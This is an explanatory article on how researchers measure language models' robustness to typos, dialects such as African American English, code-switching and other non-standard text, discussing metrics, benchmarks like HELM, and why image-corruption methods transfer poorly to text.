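# Robustness of pretrained language models to dialect, typos and naturally occurring noisy text

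## What counts as noisy text, and how is robustness to it measured?

A language model learns statistical patterns from a very large collection of text and uses them to predict how a new text continues. Chatbots, translation services and search tools use these models. Researchers mostly test language models on edited prose in a standard language, but much of what people type contains typos, follows social media spelling habits, is in a dialect, or mixes two languages. Researchers who study robustness measure how much worse a model does on such text than on edited prose, and try to find out why.

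Here is one request to a chatbot, written five ways:

- Standard English: "My landlord is still holding my deposit and he keeps ignoring my calls. What can I do?"
- With typos: "My landlrod is still holdimg my depositr and he keeps ignoring my cals. What can I do?"
- In social-media spelling: "my landlord is stilllll holding my deposit n he keeps ignoring my calls, wat can i do??"
- In African American English: "My landlord still holding my deposit and he be ignoring my calls. What can I do?"
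- Code-switched between English and Spanish: "My landlord todavía tiene mi depósito and he keeps ignoring my calls. ¿Qué puedo hacer?"

### Slips, choices and varieties

Noisy text is the field's term for everything after the first line of that list. The term is not very good because it covers both writing that its author would want to correct and writing that its author would not.

A typo is a slip in typing that the writer would correct. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers four kinds: two swapped letters (landlrod), a neighbouring key in place of the right one (holdimg), an extra letter (depositr) and a missing letter (cals).

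The other writers would not change their messages. The person who typed "stilllll" stretched the word for emphasis. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) lists emphasis among the motives for deliberate misspelling, along with showing membership of a group and getting past censors. The ordinary Spanish in the last message is an example of code-switching, which means using two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. Bilingual people often do this with each other.

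African American English (AAE) is a dialect, that is, a variety of a language with its own consistent grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Mainly African Americans speak it. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, describe it as systematic and rule-governed, a view that linguists have held since William Labov's work of 1972. The "be" in "he be ignoring my calls" follows one of those rules: it marks something that happens habitually. An editor who changed it to "he is ignoring my calls" would remove a piece of the meaning. (Some papers call the variety African American Vernacular English, AAVE, or African American Language, AAL. The usual point of comparison is Standard American English, SAE, the variety that US schools teach and most English test sets use; it also goes by Mainstream American English or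 Standard English.)

Dialects differ in vocabulary and spelling as well as grammar. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a British customer who asks a shopping assistant for "red pants" and means underwear. According to the paper, more than 80% of the world's 1.6 billion English speakers do not use Standard American English.

The would-you-correct-it test does not sort every case clearly. Linguists who study language learners separate mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, from errors, which come from not knowing the rule. Learners cannot fix errors unaided but would usually welcome the correction, so the test groups errors with slips. Missing French accents are harder to classify, because one person drops an accent by accident and another never uses accents online, and both produce the same spelling. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie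 and colleagues, 2026) tested models on everyday departures from standard French such as "ecole" for "école" and "jai" for "j'ai". Sometimes there is no single standard to correct towards, as with "labor" and "labour", which are each standard in some varieties of English.

The term "noise" comes from Claude Shannon's communication theory, where it means a random disturbance that damages a message on its way to the receiver. That definition fits a typo fairly well, but not a dialect, which is neither random nor damage. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (Borenstein, 2025) found no agreed definition among language researchers. Some count any departure from the intended or correct text, while others add informal expressions, irrelevant text or mixed languages. One proposal that Borenstein discusses classifies non-standard content as harmful noise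 if removing it improves a model's performance, and as useful noise if removing it worsens performance. Borenstein objects that some of the "harmful" material is simply how a group of people communicates, and that standardising it suppresses real diversity. The proposal is also a poor way to classify text because its labels depend on the model. The AAE message above could be harmful noise for one model and not for another, depending on their training data.

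### The machinery, briefly

Developers first pretrain a language model on a large general collection of text, mostly from the web, then fine-tune it on a particular task or on following instructions. A subword tokeniser cuts all text into pieces before it reaches the model. It keeps common words whole and breaks others into fragments, so a single wrong letter can change the cuts. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, usually with known right answers.

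Noisy text is one example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The size of the shift depends on the model's training data. Social-media spelling is a large shift for a model trained on encyclopaedia articles and a small one for a model whose pretraining data included billions of forum posts.

Noisy text can be natural, meaning that people produced the errors or variants, or synthetic, meaning that a program inserted them into clean text. Sperduti and Moreo also describe a hybrid of the two, in which researchers collect real misspellings into lists and insert them into correct sentences.

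### Points, percentages and what they hide

The robustness gap is the difference between a model's score on clean or standard text and its score on the noisy or dialect version. The obvious way to state it is the absolute drop, in percentage points: clean score minus noisy score. Many papers state the relative drop instead, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues compute as

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{noisy score} - \text{clean score}}{\text{clean score}}$$

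so that a loss comes out negative. The choice between them is not cosmetic. Suppose model A falls from 90% to 81% and model B from 40% to 34%. A has lost 9 points and B only 6, so B looks sturdier. But A has lost 10% of what it could do and B has lost 15%, so A looks sturdier.

This happens with real models. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, gave the same reasoning problems to models in Standard English and in AAE. OpenAI's GPT-4o lost more points than the much smaller Mistral-7B and, in relative terms, half as much:

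| Model | Clean or standard | Noisy or dialect | Points lost | Relative drop | Share of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 90 | 81 | 9 | −10% | 10 → 19 |
| B (invented) | 40 | 34 | 6 | −15% | 60 → 66 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | −13.9% | 16.8 → 28.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.7 | 21.4 | 8.3 | −27.9% | 70.3 → 78.6 |

The last column shows the relative increase in errors. A's errors almost double, while B's rise by a tenth, so B again ranks ahead of A.

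Conclusions about model size can depend on whether the loss in performance is measured as a relative drop or in points. With typos in 10% of words, Zhao, Liu and colleagues report relative drops of 9.9%, 5.7% and 3.7% for the small, medium and large versions of Google's Gemma, and interpret the trend as a mild gain in robustness with scale. Converted back into points, the losses are roughly 2.4, 2.9 and 2.3, which show hardly any trend.

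The drop in points measures how many more requests in a hundred will fail, and the relative drop measures how much of a model's accuracy is lost. Both can mislead when clean accuracy is close to chance. On a four-option question, guessing scores 25%, so a model that scores 28% on clean text has almost nothing to lose and will look very robust. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, a 2026 comparison of 41 models that sort users' messages by what the user wants, therefore limits its discussion of typos to the 28 that scored above 30% on clean text. The model with the best clean score, Qwen2-7B-Instruct at 71.8%, lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as the related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The test used 500 messages and a single random draw of typos, so that ratio is imprecise, but clean accuracy evidently does not settle which model to trust with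 noisy input. It is best to report both the clean and noisy scores, since readers can work out the other figures from them.

### When the average stays put

An accuracy drop is a net figure, so it can hide changes when losses and gains cancel. The flip rate, which is the share of items on which the model's answer changes between the original and altered versions, counts changes in both directions. An example from outside text is *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), which tests models that locate buttons and other items on a computer screen. A change of visual style altered 698 of 4,680 predictions, about one in seven. Of these, 378 got worse and 320 got better, and the net change in accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

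Flip rates count changed answers without measuring how the changes affect accuracy. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, put false health claims before medical questions and found that two models changed their answers equally often, on about 19.5% of items. One lost 6 percentage points of accuracy and the other lost 8, but with 300 questions per model, that difference is only six questions and is weak evidence that the models differ. A model that samples its answers at random will also change some of them when the input stays the same, so Zhao and Yang turned random sampling off.

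Yu and colleagues grouped the questions each model had answered correctly by how far its top answer led the runner-up. In all six models, the group with the narrowest leads had the most answers change from right to wrong when the text was altered. Accuracy fell by only 0.63 to 1.79 points with about one word in ten altered (one in twenty for missing apostrophes), but the probabilities the models assigned to answers also got worse, and not always in proportion to the loss of accuracy. For example, Qwen3-32B lost fewer points than the smaller Qwen3-14B, but the probabilities it gave to right answers deteriorated more.

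A stricter measure is worst-case accuracy. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a wide-ranging benchmark, tests a model on several versions of each item, with changes such as altered capitals and common misspellings, and keeps the worst result. Suppose a model gets 90% of the clean items right, 88% of the items with typos and 88% of the lower-case ones. With these same three averages, its worst-case accuracy could be as high as 88% if it fails on much the same items each time, but would be 66% if it fails on different items each time. Adding more versions can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it, so two such figures are comparable only if they come from the same set of changes.

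### Measuring without right answers

All of these measures need items with right answers, and most naturally occurring text, such as a tweet, has none. For such text, researchers can instead measure how badly the model predicts it. The traditional measure is perplexity, which rises with the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. Tokenisers split text into tokens differently, so perplexity is awkward for comparing models with different tokenisers.

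Take the word "landlord". Model C's tokeniser keeps it whole, and the model gives it a probability of 1/16. Model D's tokeniser cuts it into "land" and "lord", and the model gives each piece 1/4, which multiplies to 1/16 as well. The two models are equally good at predicting the word. Yet C's perplexity on it is 16 and D's is 4, simply because D spreads the same surprise over two pieces. Bits per byte removes the artefact by dividing the total surprise by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store it. In the notation of *Byte Language Models* (2026), with a text of |T| tokens and |B| bytes, and an average loss L per token in natural logarithms,

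$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{|T|}{|B|}\cdot\frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Both models have a total surprise of 4 bits over 8 bytes, so both score 0.5. Lower is better. (An accented letter such as "é" takes two bytes where "e" takes one, so the measure is fair between models on one text and less so between languages.)

How well a model predicts a text does not fully determine how well it performs a task on that text. Lin and colleagues added typos to their Standard English problems until the text was as unpredictable to the models as the AAE versions, but the larger models still did better on the problems with typos than on the AAE ones. High perplexity or bits per byte can warn of a problem, but task accuracy has to be measured on the task itself.

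### Why the same question has to appear twice

HELM uses bits per byte to compare 50,000 tweets from areas with the highest African American share of the population against 50,000 from areas with the highest White share. The two groups differ in more than dialect. Their tweets may also differ in topic, length, names and links, any of which could make one set harder to predict. Accuracy comparisons have the same problem. If speakers of African American English in a test ask about tax forms and speakers of Standard American English ask about film times, the effect of the harder topic will look like an effect of dialect.

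Robustness can be measured with a parallel test set, in which each item has two versions with the same meaning and the same correct answer. This is easy to build for typos, since a program can make the second version from the first, as long as it doesn't change anything the answer depends on. Zhao, Liu and colleagues leave numbers unchanged for this reason. Yu and colleagues built 4,200 sets of three versions: an original, a lightly altered version, and a more heavily altered version that kept all the lighter edits. After checks by two AI models and three human annotators, they replaced four sets.

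For dialect, the second version is expensive because people have to write it. Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 problems from seven existing benchmarks. AAE speakers then checked each other's versions for naturalness, and non-speakers checked that the facts were unchanged. Programs that apply grammar rules are cheaper but can produce badly flawed dialect. Oh and colleagues show an earlier system's Irish English output containing the words "Thou have any tips", in which their Irish annotators called the "thou" archaic. Tests built on such sentences don't show how well models handle the dialect people actually use.

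Pairing keeps the content the same across dialects, but it does not make the content representative. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compares dialect and standard German versions of the same texts and finds nearly identical bias for biographies and geography. This suggests that topic has little effect, but every text came from Wikipedia. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its paired English data do not cover the full range of situations in which people use a dialect. HELM makes the more basic objection that rewritten items start from one group's questions, so they cannot detect unfairness that arises because another group asks about other things. That is a good reason to collect scores by group as well, as HELM does. Such scores can show that AAE speakers get worse service, but paired items are still needed to show that the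 dialect is the cause.

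## Why does text have no clean counterpart to image corruptions?

Image classifiers have had a standard robustness test since 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich damaged copies of ImageNet's validation images in 15 ways for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Several groups have tried to build an equivalent for text but ran into problems that the image version mostly avoids.

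### How ImageNet-C works

The 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Most imitate damage with a physical cause. Gaussian noise appears in low light, motion blur when the camera moves quickly, frost when ice crystals coat a lens, and JPEG artefacts when software compresses the file. Each corruption comes in five severities, so every image has 75 damaged versions. Networks should be trained on ordinary images, with the corruptions used only for testing.

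Fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates are not comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the share of images that network $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

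The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. On clean images it made 55% as many errors as AlexNet (an error rate of 23.9% against 43.5%), so its advantage was smaller on corrupted images. A companion score, the relative mCE, subtracts each network's error rate on clean images before dividing. It hardly improved between AlexNet and ResNet, which means that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

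Image corruptions make a clean test for four reasons. First, they don't change the right answer, since a frog in a foggy image is still a frog. The formula depends on this because it counts any answer other than the original label as an error. Second, their severity can be graded. Third, their cause has little to do with who took the picture. Fourth, the same code can apply a given corruption to every image.

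Images do not meet all of these conditions perfectly. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severities as ranging from negligible to pulverizing, and *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. But researchers can check the severities against human vision. For *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024), 7,718 people classified images under 14 graded corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich's method is still in use. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies 49 corruptions to models that process images and text together, and ranks the models by mCE.

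### Does the right answer survive?

A photograph contains tens of thousands of pixels, and losing a few rarely matters. In text, a single changed character can alter the correct label, as Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) point out in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*. "What is 15% of 80?" and "What is 25% of 80?" differ by one digit and have different answers. One wrong letter turns "I can now eat nuts" into "I can not eat nuts". The altered sentence also looks normal, while damage to a photograph is usually visible.

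Changes to whole words are worse because they can reverse a text's meaning. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of texts that algorithms altered to fool classifiers, includes a negative review that became positive when "amateurish" was changed to "enthusiastic". Even when algorithms swapped in synonyms, human raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning, whether or not they saw it in context.

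In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) asked 20 people to compare altered sentences with the originals. The participants judged that 94% of sentences with character edits, repeated words, or changes of verb tense or agreement were understandable and kept their meaning. For deleted words, synonyms, negations and shuffled word order, they judged that only 39% still made sense and fitted the original label. Another 12% made sense but needed a new label, and 49% no longer made sense.

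Whether the label stays correct also depends on the task. Moradi and Samwald negated one question to read "What planet is not known as the 'red' planet?" Their task was to classify questions by the type of answer wanted, which the negation didn't change. If the task were to answer the question, Mars would no longer be correct.

One remedy is to check every item, which is slow. Moradi and Samwald needed about a minute for each deletion, synonym swap or negation, and stopped at 200 usable items per dataset. At that rate, checking a text benchmark as large as ImageNet-C, with 75 versions of 50,000 items, would take one person about seven years of nonstop work. Another remedy is to protect the words that matter most. Zhao and colleagues' typo generator, MulTypo, leaves numbers unchanged, which they concede makes the noise slightly less realistic. People do mistype digits, and those typos are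 among the ones with the worst consequences.

### Twice the noise is not twice the difficulty

Severity levels do not have to be evenly spaced, because dividing by AlexNet's errors absorbs uneven steps. They do have to come in the right order and mean roughly the same thing for every item. Text fails on both counts, as the word-deletion experiments of Desai and colleagues show. They removed words from film reviews and measured how often a classifier still recognised the reviewer's opinion. Deleting eight random words took one classifier from 86.7% to 76.4% on a set of single-sentence reviews, and only from 87.3% to 86.3% on a set of long ones. (Eight words are nearly half of an 18-word sentence and about 3% of a 233-word review.)

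The effect also depends on which words are deleted. Another classifier scored 89.5% on the original short reviews. Deleting eight random words lowered its score to 76.2%, and deleting only the word that had most influenced its decision, as estimated by a standard tool called LIME, lowered it to 77.0%. Gaussian noise on a photograph has less of this problem because it covers the whole picture.

How performance falls as noise increases also depends on the model. Moradi and Samwald allowed up to one, two, three or four character edits per question, and BERT, a language model from 2018, lost 15.8, 17.2, 18.0 and 18.3 points. Most of the loss came with the first edit. By contrast, in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), a Qwen3 reasoning model wrote out a corrected version of almost every garbled problem before solving it. It failed to do this only at typo settings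 of 70 and above, where the words were beyond recovery. No single set of noise rates would be a sensible severity scale for both models.

The same error rate can also describe different kinds of errors. Zhao and colleagues gave a small Gemma model school maths problems in four languages and corrupted the same share of words with random letters, real errors from Wikipedia's edit history, or keyboard typos simulated by MulTypo.

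| Share of words altered | Random letters | Wikipedia errors | Keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

The model solved more problems with keyboard slips in 70% of words than with random letters in 40%. (The Wikipedia errors include some whole-word swaps, which makes them harsher than pure typos.) So "70% typos" could mean a score of 12 or 39, depending on which program made the typos. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber* that two studies reporting results on "typos" may not have made the same edit, and offers a public catalogue of 68 named text alterations as a remedy. The rule-based alterations produce the same output every time under the same settings, while those written by a language model can vary. Using the same rule-based alterations would make studies comparable, but it would not make the alterations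 equally difficult, and Tran says no single threshold for preserved meaning holds across all of them.

### Whose errors are they?

Image corruptions such as fog and blur are mostly unrelated to who took the photograph, although cheap phones do take grainier pictures than expensive ones. Departures from standard spelling and grammar reveal a good deal about the writer. For example, "I am here since two years" suggests a first language such as German, and the habitual "be" of African American English suggests that the writer belongs to a particular community.

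Different kinds of errors occur together in natural text. People writing in a second language also make typos, so a test that adds typos only to flawless native English leaves them out. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) therefore tests models on four versions of each prompt: standard, second-language English, typos, and both. Adding the separate performance losses and subtracting the joint loss gives an interaction term. Unless this term is zero, testing the two problems separately and adding the losses gives the wrong total for people who have both.

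The bundles also go with particular uses. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) predicts that legal AI will do substantially worse for people who represent themselves than benchmarks built on lawyers' text suggest. The prediction is extrapolated from general research on noisy prompts, and the paper calls for tests in law.

For some tasks, the correct output depends on the writer's errors. A program that grades spelling has to detect misspellings, so it would grade poorly if it were robust to them. In image classification, the correct label rarely depends on a corruption such as fog.

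### A different keyboard, a different error

Code that adds motion blur works on any photograph, but code that adds typos has to be designed for the language and the keyboard. MulTypo uses a separate keyboard layout for each of its 12 languages and swaps two neighbouring letters only when different hands would type them. Zhao and colleagues left out Chinese because people type it by sound and then pick characters from a list, and a simulation would have to copy that process. They also left out typing on phones, where the errors and the interference from autocorrect are different.

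Most people type Japanese by spelling the sounds in Roman letters, which software called an input method editor converts into Japanese characters. A slip happens before the conversion, so the reader sees only the converted text. Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, simulated five such errors in 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 models. They altered about 10% of the eligible characters or words in each question and left the answer options unchanged.

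| Error | Intended | Result | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 60.9% |
| Two keys in the wrong order | sanka → 参加 (participation) | sanak → 三亜k (nonsense) | 56.2% |
| One wrong key | noseru → 乗せる (place on) | nosetu → の節 (phrase) | 54.2% |
| Right keys, wrong word chosen | sanka → 参加 (participation) | sanka → 酸化 (oxidation) | 60.5% |
| Japanese input left on for an English word | minecraft | みねcらft | 60.9% |
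| Double-width letters | AI | ＡＩ | 61.0% |

One wrong key usually changes a single letter in an English word, but in Japanese it can replace the whole word with other characters. Models averaged 84.7% on the original commonsense questions, and both kinds of keystroke error lowered scores by more than ten points. Swapping characters in finished Japanese text, as English tests do, would not reproduce these errors and would introduce others that few Japanese typists make.

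The homophone result is surprising. In one question "at present" became "original sin", which is pronounced the same, and the model still answered correctly. Mibayashi and Ohshima suggest that the rest of the sentence held enough information. I would not conclude much from the small losses in the last three rows, though. The program could swap homophones only from a preset list, and the last two errors affect only Roman letters and digits, so some questions may have had little or nothing to change.

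### Copying the recipe anyway

Desai and colleagues name ImageNet-C as a major inspiration. They applied three corruptions (spelling errors, text noise such as stray symbols, and synonyms) to 1, 3, 5 or 8 words per text, using the number of words as the severity level. With four datasets, two classifiers, and a choice between random words and the influential words found by LIME, this gave 192 corrupted test sets. Accuracy mostly fell as the number of corrupted words rose, and most steeply on the single-sentence reviews. But on those reviews, one classifier's accuracy went up by 4.8% as synonyms replaced more words. Desai and colleagues think some of the synonyms conveyed the reviewer's opinion better than the original words did. They also accept that their spelling errors and noise could change what a text means, in which case some of the measured errors were correct readings of the changed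 text.

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) came closer to ImageNet-C in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*. They tested models that connect images with captions, so they could corrupt either. They applied 17 corruptions to the images, most of them from ImageNet-C, at five severities. They applied 16 alterations to the captions: six to characters, five to words and five to whole sentences. The character and word edits have five severities each, but the sentence edits have only one, because a change such as rewriting a sentence in the passive has no obvious degrees. This gives 60 text conditions.

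Small edits to a caption can change its meaning. In "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples", one character edit turned "filled" into "fillet". A word insertion produced "An old orange metal bowl strainer", which might no longer be true of the picture. Qiu and colleagues therefore used a separate model to score how similar each altered caption was to its original. If the score fell below a threshold, they altered the caption again, up to 100 times, and dropped it if it never passed.

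The filter is sensible, but it interferes with the severity scale. Heavier edits should fail more often, so the captions that survive at high severity will tend to be those where the edits happened to be harmless. The filter also makes it hard to interpret one of the study's main findings, that the models were more sensitive to damaged pictures than to damaged text. Level 3 blur and level 3 typos have no common unit, and only the text had to pass a test of preserved meaning.

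*Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) works around the lack of labels. It applies 23 text corruptions in three levels to captions, has a model generate an image from each corrupted caption, and scores how well the image matches the original caption. This method still assumes the corrupted caption describes the same image as the original.

### Semantic robustness

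In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) think there is a deeper problem with copying the notion of robustness from work on images. An image classifier counts as robust if its answer stays the same for every input within a small distance of the original. Language researchers applied this idea to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. For "the movie was good", a robust model must give the same answer everywhere within a small ball around each word's vector.

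Critics raise several objections to requiring a model to give the same prediction throughout a ball around each word's vector. Almost every point in the ball corresponds to no word, so most of the requirement concerns inputs that nobody could type. Restricting it to real words fixes that but covers only substitutions and deletions, so a model can pass for "the film was nice" and fail on "an enjoyable thriller". The vectors for "good" and "bad" are also often close together because the two words appear in similar sentences, so a strict version of the requirement could force a model to give the same verdict on opposite reviews.

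Their alternative, semantic robustness, replaces distance with a linguistic rule. A rule takes a text and produces variations that show some phenomenon, such as negation, and an idealised judge (in practice a person) rejects any variation that no longer fits the task. If $p$ is the model's performance on the original and $p'$ its performance on the variations, the model is robust to the rule when

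$$\mathbb{E}[p'] \ge p - \tau$$

for some small tolerance $\tau$. The correct answer is allowed to change. When "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good", a robust model changes its verdict, whereas the older definition rewards models for staying put.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested this with small networks that scored about 90% on ordinary film reviews but between 40% and 48% on simple negations, where guessing would get 50%. Training networks to be robust in the older sense did not reliably help. Fully connected networks scored 40% on negation without this training and 39% or 42% with it, depending on the size of the ball. On reviews with mixed feelings, their accuracy fell from 47% to below 30% with the training. These networks were tiny even for 2021, and BERT scored 79% on the negations, so the numbers are mostly of historical interest, but the argument about distance doesn't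 depend on them.

I find that argument convincing as a criticism, but the replacement tests something different. It measures whether a model understands negation or sarcasm, and a model could do well on both while misreading "landlrod". It is also less convenient than ImageNet-C, because someone has to write rules for each phenomenon and each task, and there is no natural way to average the results into one number. Dialect fits the definition quite well, since a dialect's grammar is a set of linguistic rules, provided that a speaker of the dialect acts as the judge.

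### How close do light typos come?

A defender of the image recipe could argue that it still works for typos, since everyone makes them, a few rarely change what a sentence means, and a program can produce them by the million. *HotFlip* (2017) reported that character changes rarely altered a sentence's meaning in its human study, and that word changes are much more likely to. Moradi and Samwald's 94% also supports this argument. So do the ratings in *NLP Verification* (2024), where annotators judged that about 85% to 88% of rule-based edits in two datasets kept the right label, though that figure includes word edits and is based on only ten sentences per type of edit.

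The reply is right, with some caveats, about English and similar languages at low noise rates. Moradi and Samwald's participants saw the original next to the altered sentence, which makes it easier to agree that the meaning is the same, whereas a model sees only the altered one. If 6% of items really did lose their meaning, even a perfect reader could lose up to six points. That hardly matters when BERT loses 16 points, but it matters a lot when Gemma models lose two or three to typos in 10% of words. Small gaps therefore need to be measured on items whose meaning has been checked. This is feasible for light edits, as Yu and colleagues had to replace only four of their 4,200 sets.

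The choice of typo program matters less at a 10% rate than at 70%, but it still matters. Zhao and colleagues' simulated slips and the Wikipedia errors gave nearly the same scores in maths (53.8 and 53.3) and translation, but their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test were more than five points apart.

Slips are also the only kind of noisy text the reply covers. A program can put typos in 10% of the words of any English sentence, but it can't apply a dialect that way, because a dialect's grammar governs the whole sentence and many sentences contain nothing that a particular rule applies to.

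## How have researchers tested models on noisy text?

Researchers have mostly used four designs. They sort existing text by its source or author, add noise to clean text with a program, reuse errors people have made, or have people rewrite the test items. Each design keeps different things constant, so a robustness gap means something different in each.

### Sorting text that already exists

Researchers can sort existing text without writing anything new. HELM compares how well models predict text from two sorted collections, the tweets mentioned earlier and a set of texts in national varieties of English.

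A statistical model inferred each tweet's group from the demographics of the census area it came from and the topics of its words. It assigned the tweet to a group if the estimated probability was above 80%. One tweet in the African American group reads "IMA PAY OOMFS FONE BILL ,JUS KUZ I WANNA TALK TO HER". (An "oomf" is "one of my followers".) The White group, used for comparison, also contains slips, such as "defiantly" where the writer evidently meant "definitely". Because the labels depended partly on the tweets' words, the two groups probably look more different than the people behind them are.

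The International Corpus of English is better matched, with a roughly constant mix of genres across varieties. Local teams collected about a million words for each variety under shared guidelines, 60% from speech and 40% from writing, with sources such as classrooms, courts, letters and newspapers. However, some teams followed the guidelines more closely than others, and HELM used only the cleanest parts.

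Sorting existing text by dialect lets researchers test models on language exactly as people produced it, but it doesn't separate the effects of dialect from those of topic. It also requires information about the writers, which most test sets lack, so HELM's developers could not make such comparisons for most of their tasks.

### Adding noise by rule

Noise added by rule keeps the question and (if the edits are mild) the right answer constant. HELM's program makes four changes in order. Here they are applied to a sample sentence, with dots marking the spaces in the last row:

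| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original | It is May and my landlord still has the deposit. |
| Put everything in lower case | it is may and my landlord still has the deposit. |
| Contract phrases | it's may and my landlord still has the deposit. |
| Try to misspell each word with probability 0.1 | it's may and my landlord still has teh deposit. |
| Replace each space with one to three spaces | it's··may·and···my·landlord··still·has·teh···deposit. |

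The program takes its misspellings from Wikipedia's list of common ones, using the list in reverse to replace correct spellings with wrong ones. Words that aren't on the list stay the same. The sample has nine words after the contraction, so the program would misspell none of them at least 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power). Short questions will often differ from the originals only in capitals, contractions and spacing.

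HELM combined misspellings, extra spaces and missing capitals into one altered version of the text because testing each change separately would have cost more. As a result, a drop in performance cannot be traced to any one of them.

The score is worst-case accuracy, which HELM defines as

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, m\big(\text{model}(T_j(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $n$ items, $y_i$ its right answer, $T_j(x_i)$ a version of the item, and $m$ the score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The original always counts as one of the versions, so robustness can never be higher than ordinary accuracy. It can easily be lower than accuracy on either version:

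| Question | Original | Altered | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The noise did not lower this model's overall accuracy, since it made the model get question 3 wrong but question 4 right. The model's worst-case accuracy is still 20 points lower, because the formula includes the loss but not the gain. This is reasonable for measuring how often a user can rely on an answer regardless of how they type, but it exaggerates the average harm from noise.

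In HELM, TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, scored 72.6% on questions about stories and 38.9% on the robustness test, which also used altered versions of the questions. The second figure is a worst case, since it counts the lower of the model's scores on the original and altered versions of each question. Its score on the altered questions alone could have been as high as 66.3%, if it had earned every point there that it lost on the originals. The noise therefore lowered its average score by between 6.3 and 33.7 points.

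### Typos under robustness, dialect under fairness

HELM reports the effect of typos as robustness and the effect of dialect as fairness, although it produces and scores both in the same way. For dialect, it replaces standard words with African American English (AAE) ones from a list, makes the same replacements in the reference answers, and keeps the worst result, as it does for typos. Its other fairness tests swap names or pronouns.

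It makes sense to report results on typos and dialect separately. Anyone can mistype a word, but a drop in performance on African American English (AAE) affects one group of people, and an average over all users would hide it. Using the same method to test both is harder to justify, because a dialect is more than a set of changed words.

HELM's developers wrote that they did not consider their word swaps a strong simulation of AAE, even leaving aside the missing grammar. They expected the swaps to overestimate any disparity and preferred that to underestimating it. This is plausible for vocabulary, since the program makes every swap it can and few speakers would use that many dialect words at once. But swapping words cannot produce grammatical features such as the habitual "be". A model that knows AAE vocabulary but misunderstands its grammar would pass this test, so the test could just as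 well underestimate the disparity.

HELM leaves summarisation out of both its robustness and fairness tests because its developers doubted that the measurement would be valid. Typos in a question with a short answer usually don't change the right answer. It is much harder to say how a reference summary should change when the article does. The developers' caution is sensible, but it means HELM's results cover classification, question answering and search, and leave out the longer texts that people now often ask chatbots to write.

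Within about a year, the same Stanford group had dropped these tests from its main benchmark. In *HELM Lite*, Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explained that the simple robustness and fairness scores had been well correlated with accuracy. This is a weak reason, partly because the original items count towards both scores, which builds some of the correlation into the formula. A strong correlation also doesn't rule out large losses, since it would be perfect if every model lost 30 points to typos. It shows that the extra scores would rarely change which model comes first, which may be enough for a leaderboard. HELM Lite also dropped the measurement of how well models predict text, since probabilities were no longer available for many newer models. The framework went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to the software documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language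 Models (HELM)*.

### Counting unchanged answers

Other researchers built general toolkits for altering text. *TextFlint* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2021) offers 20 alterations for any task and 60 for particular tasks. The general ones include neighbouring-key typos ("worf" for "word"), random typos ("Irland"), common misspellings ("difinately") and errors software makes when reading text from images ("l1ke").

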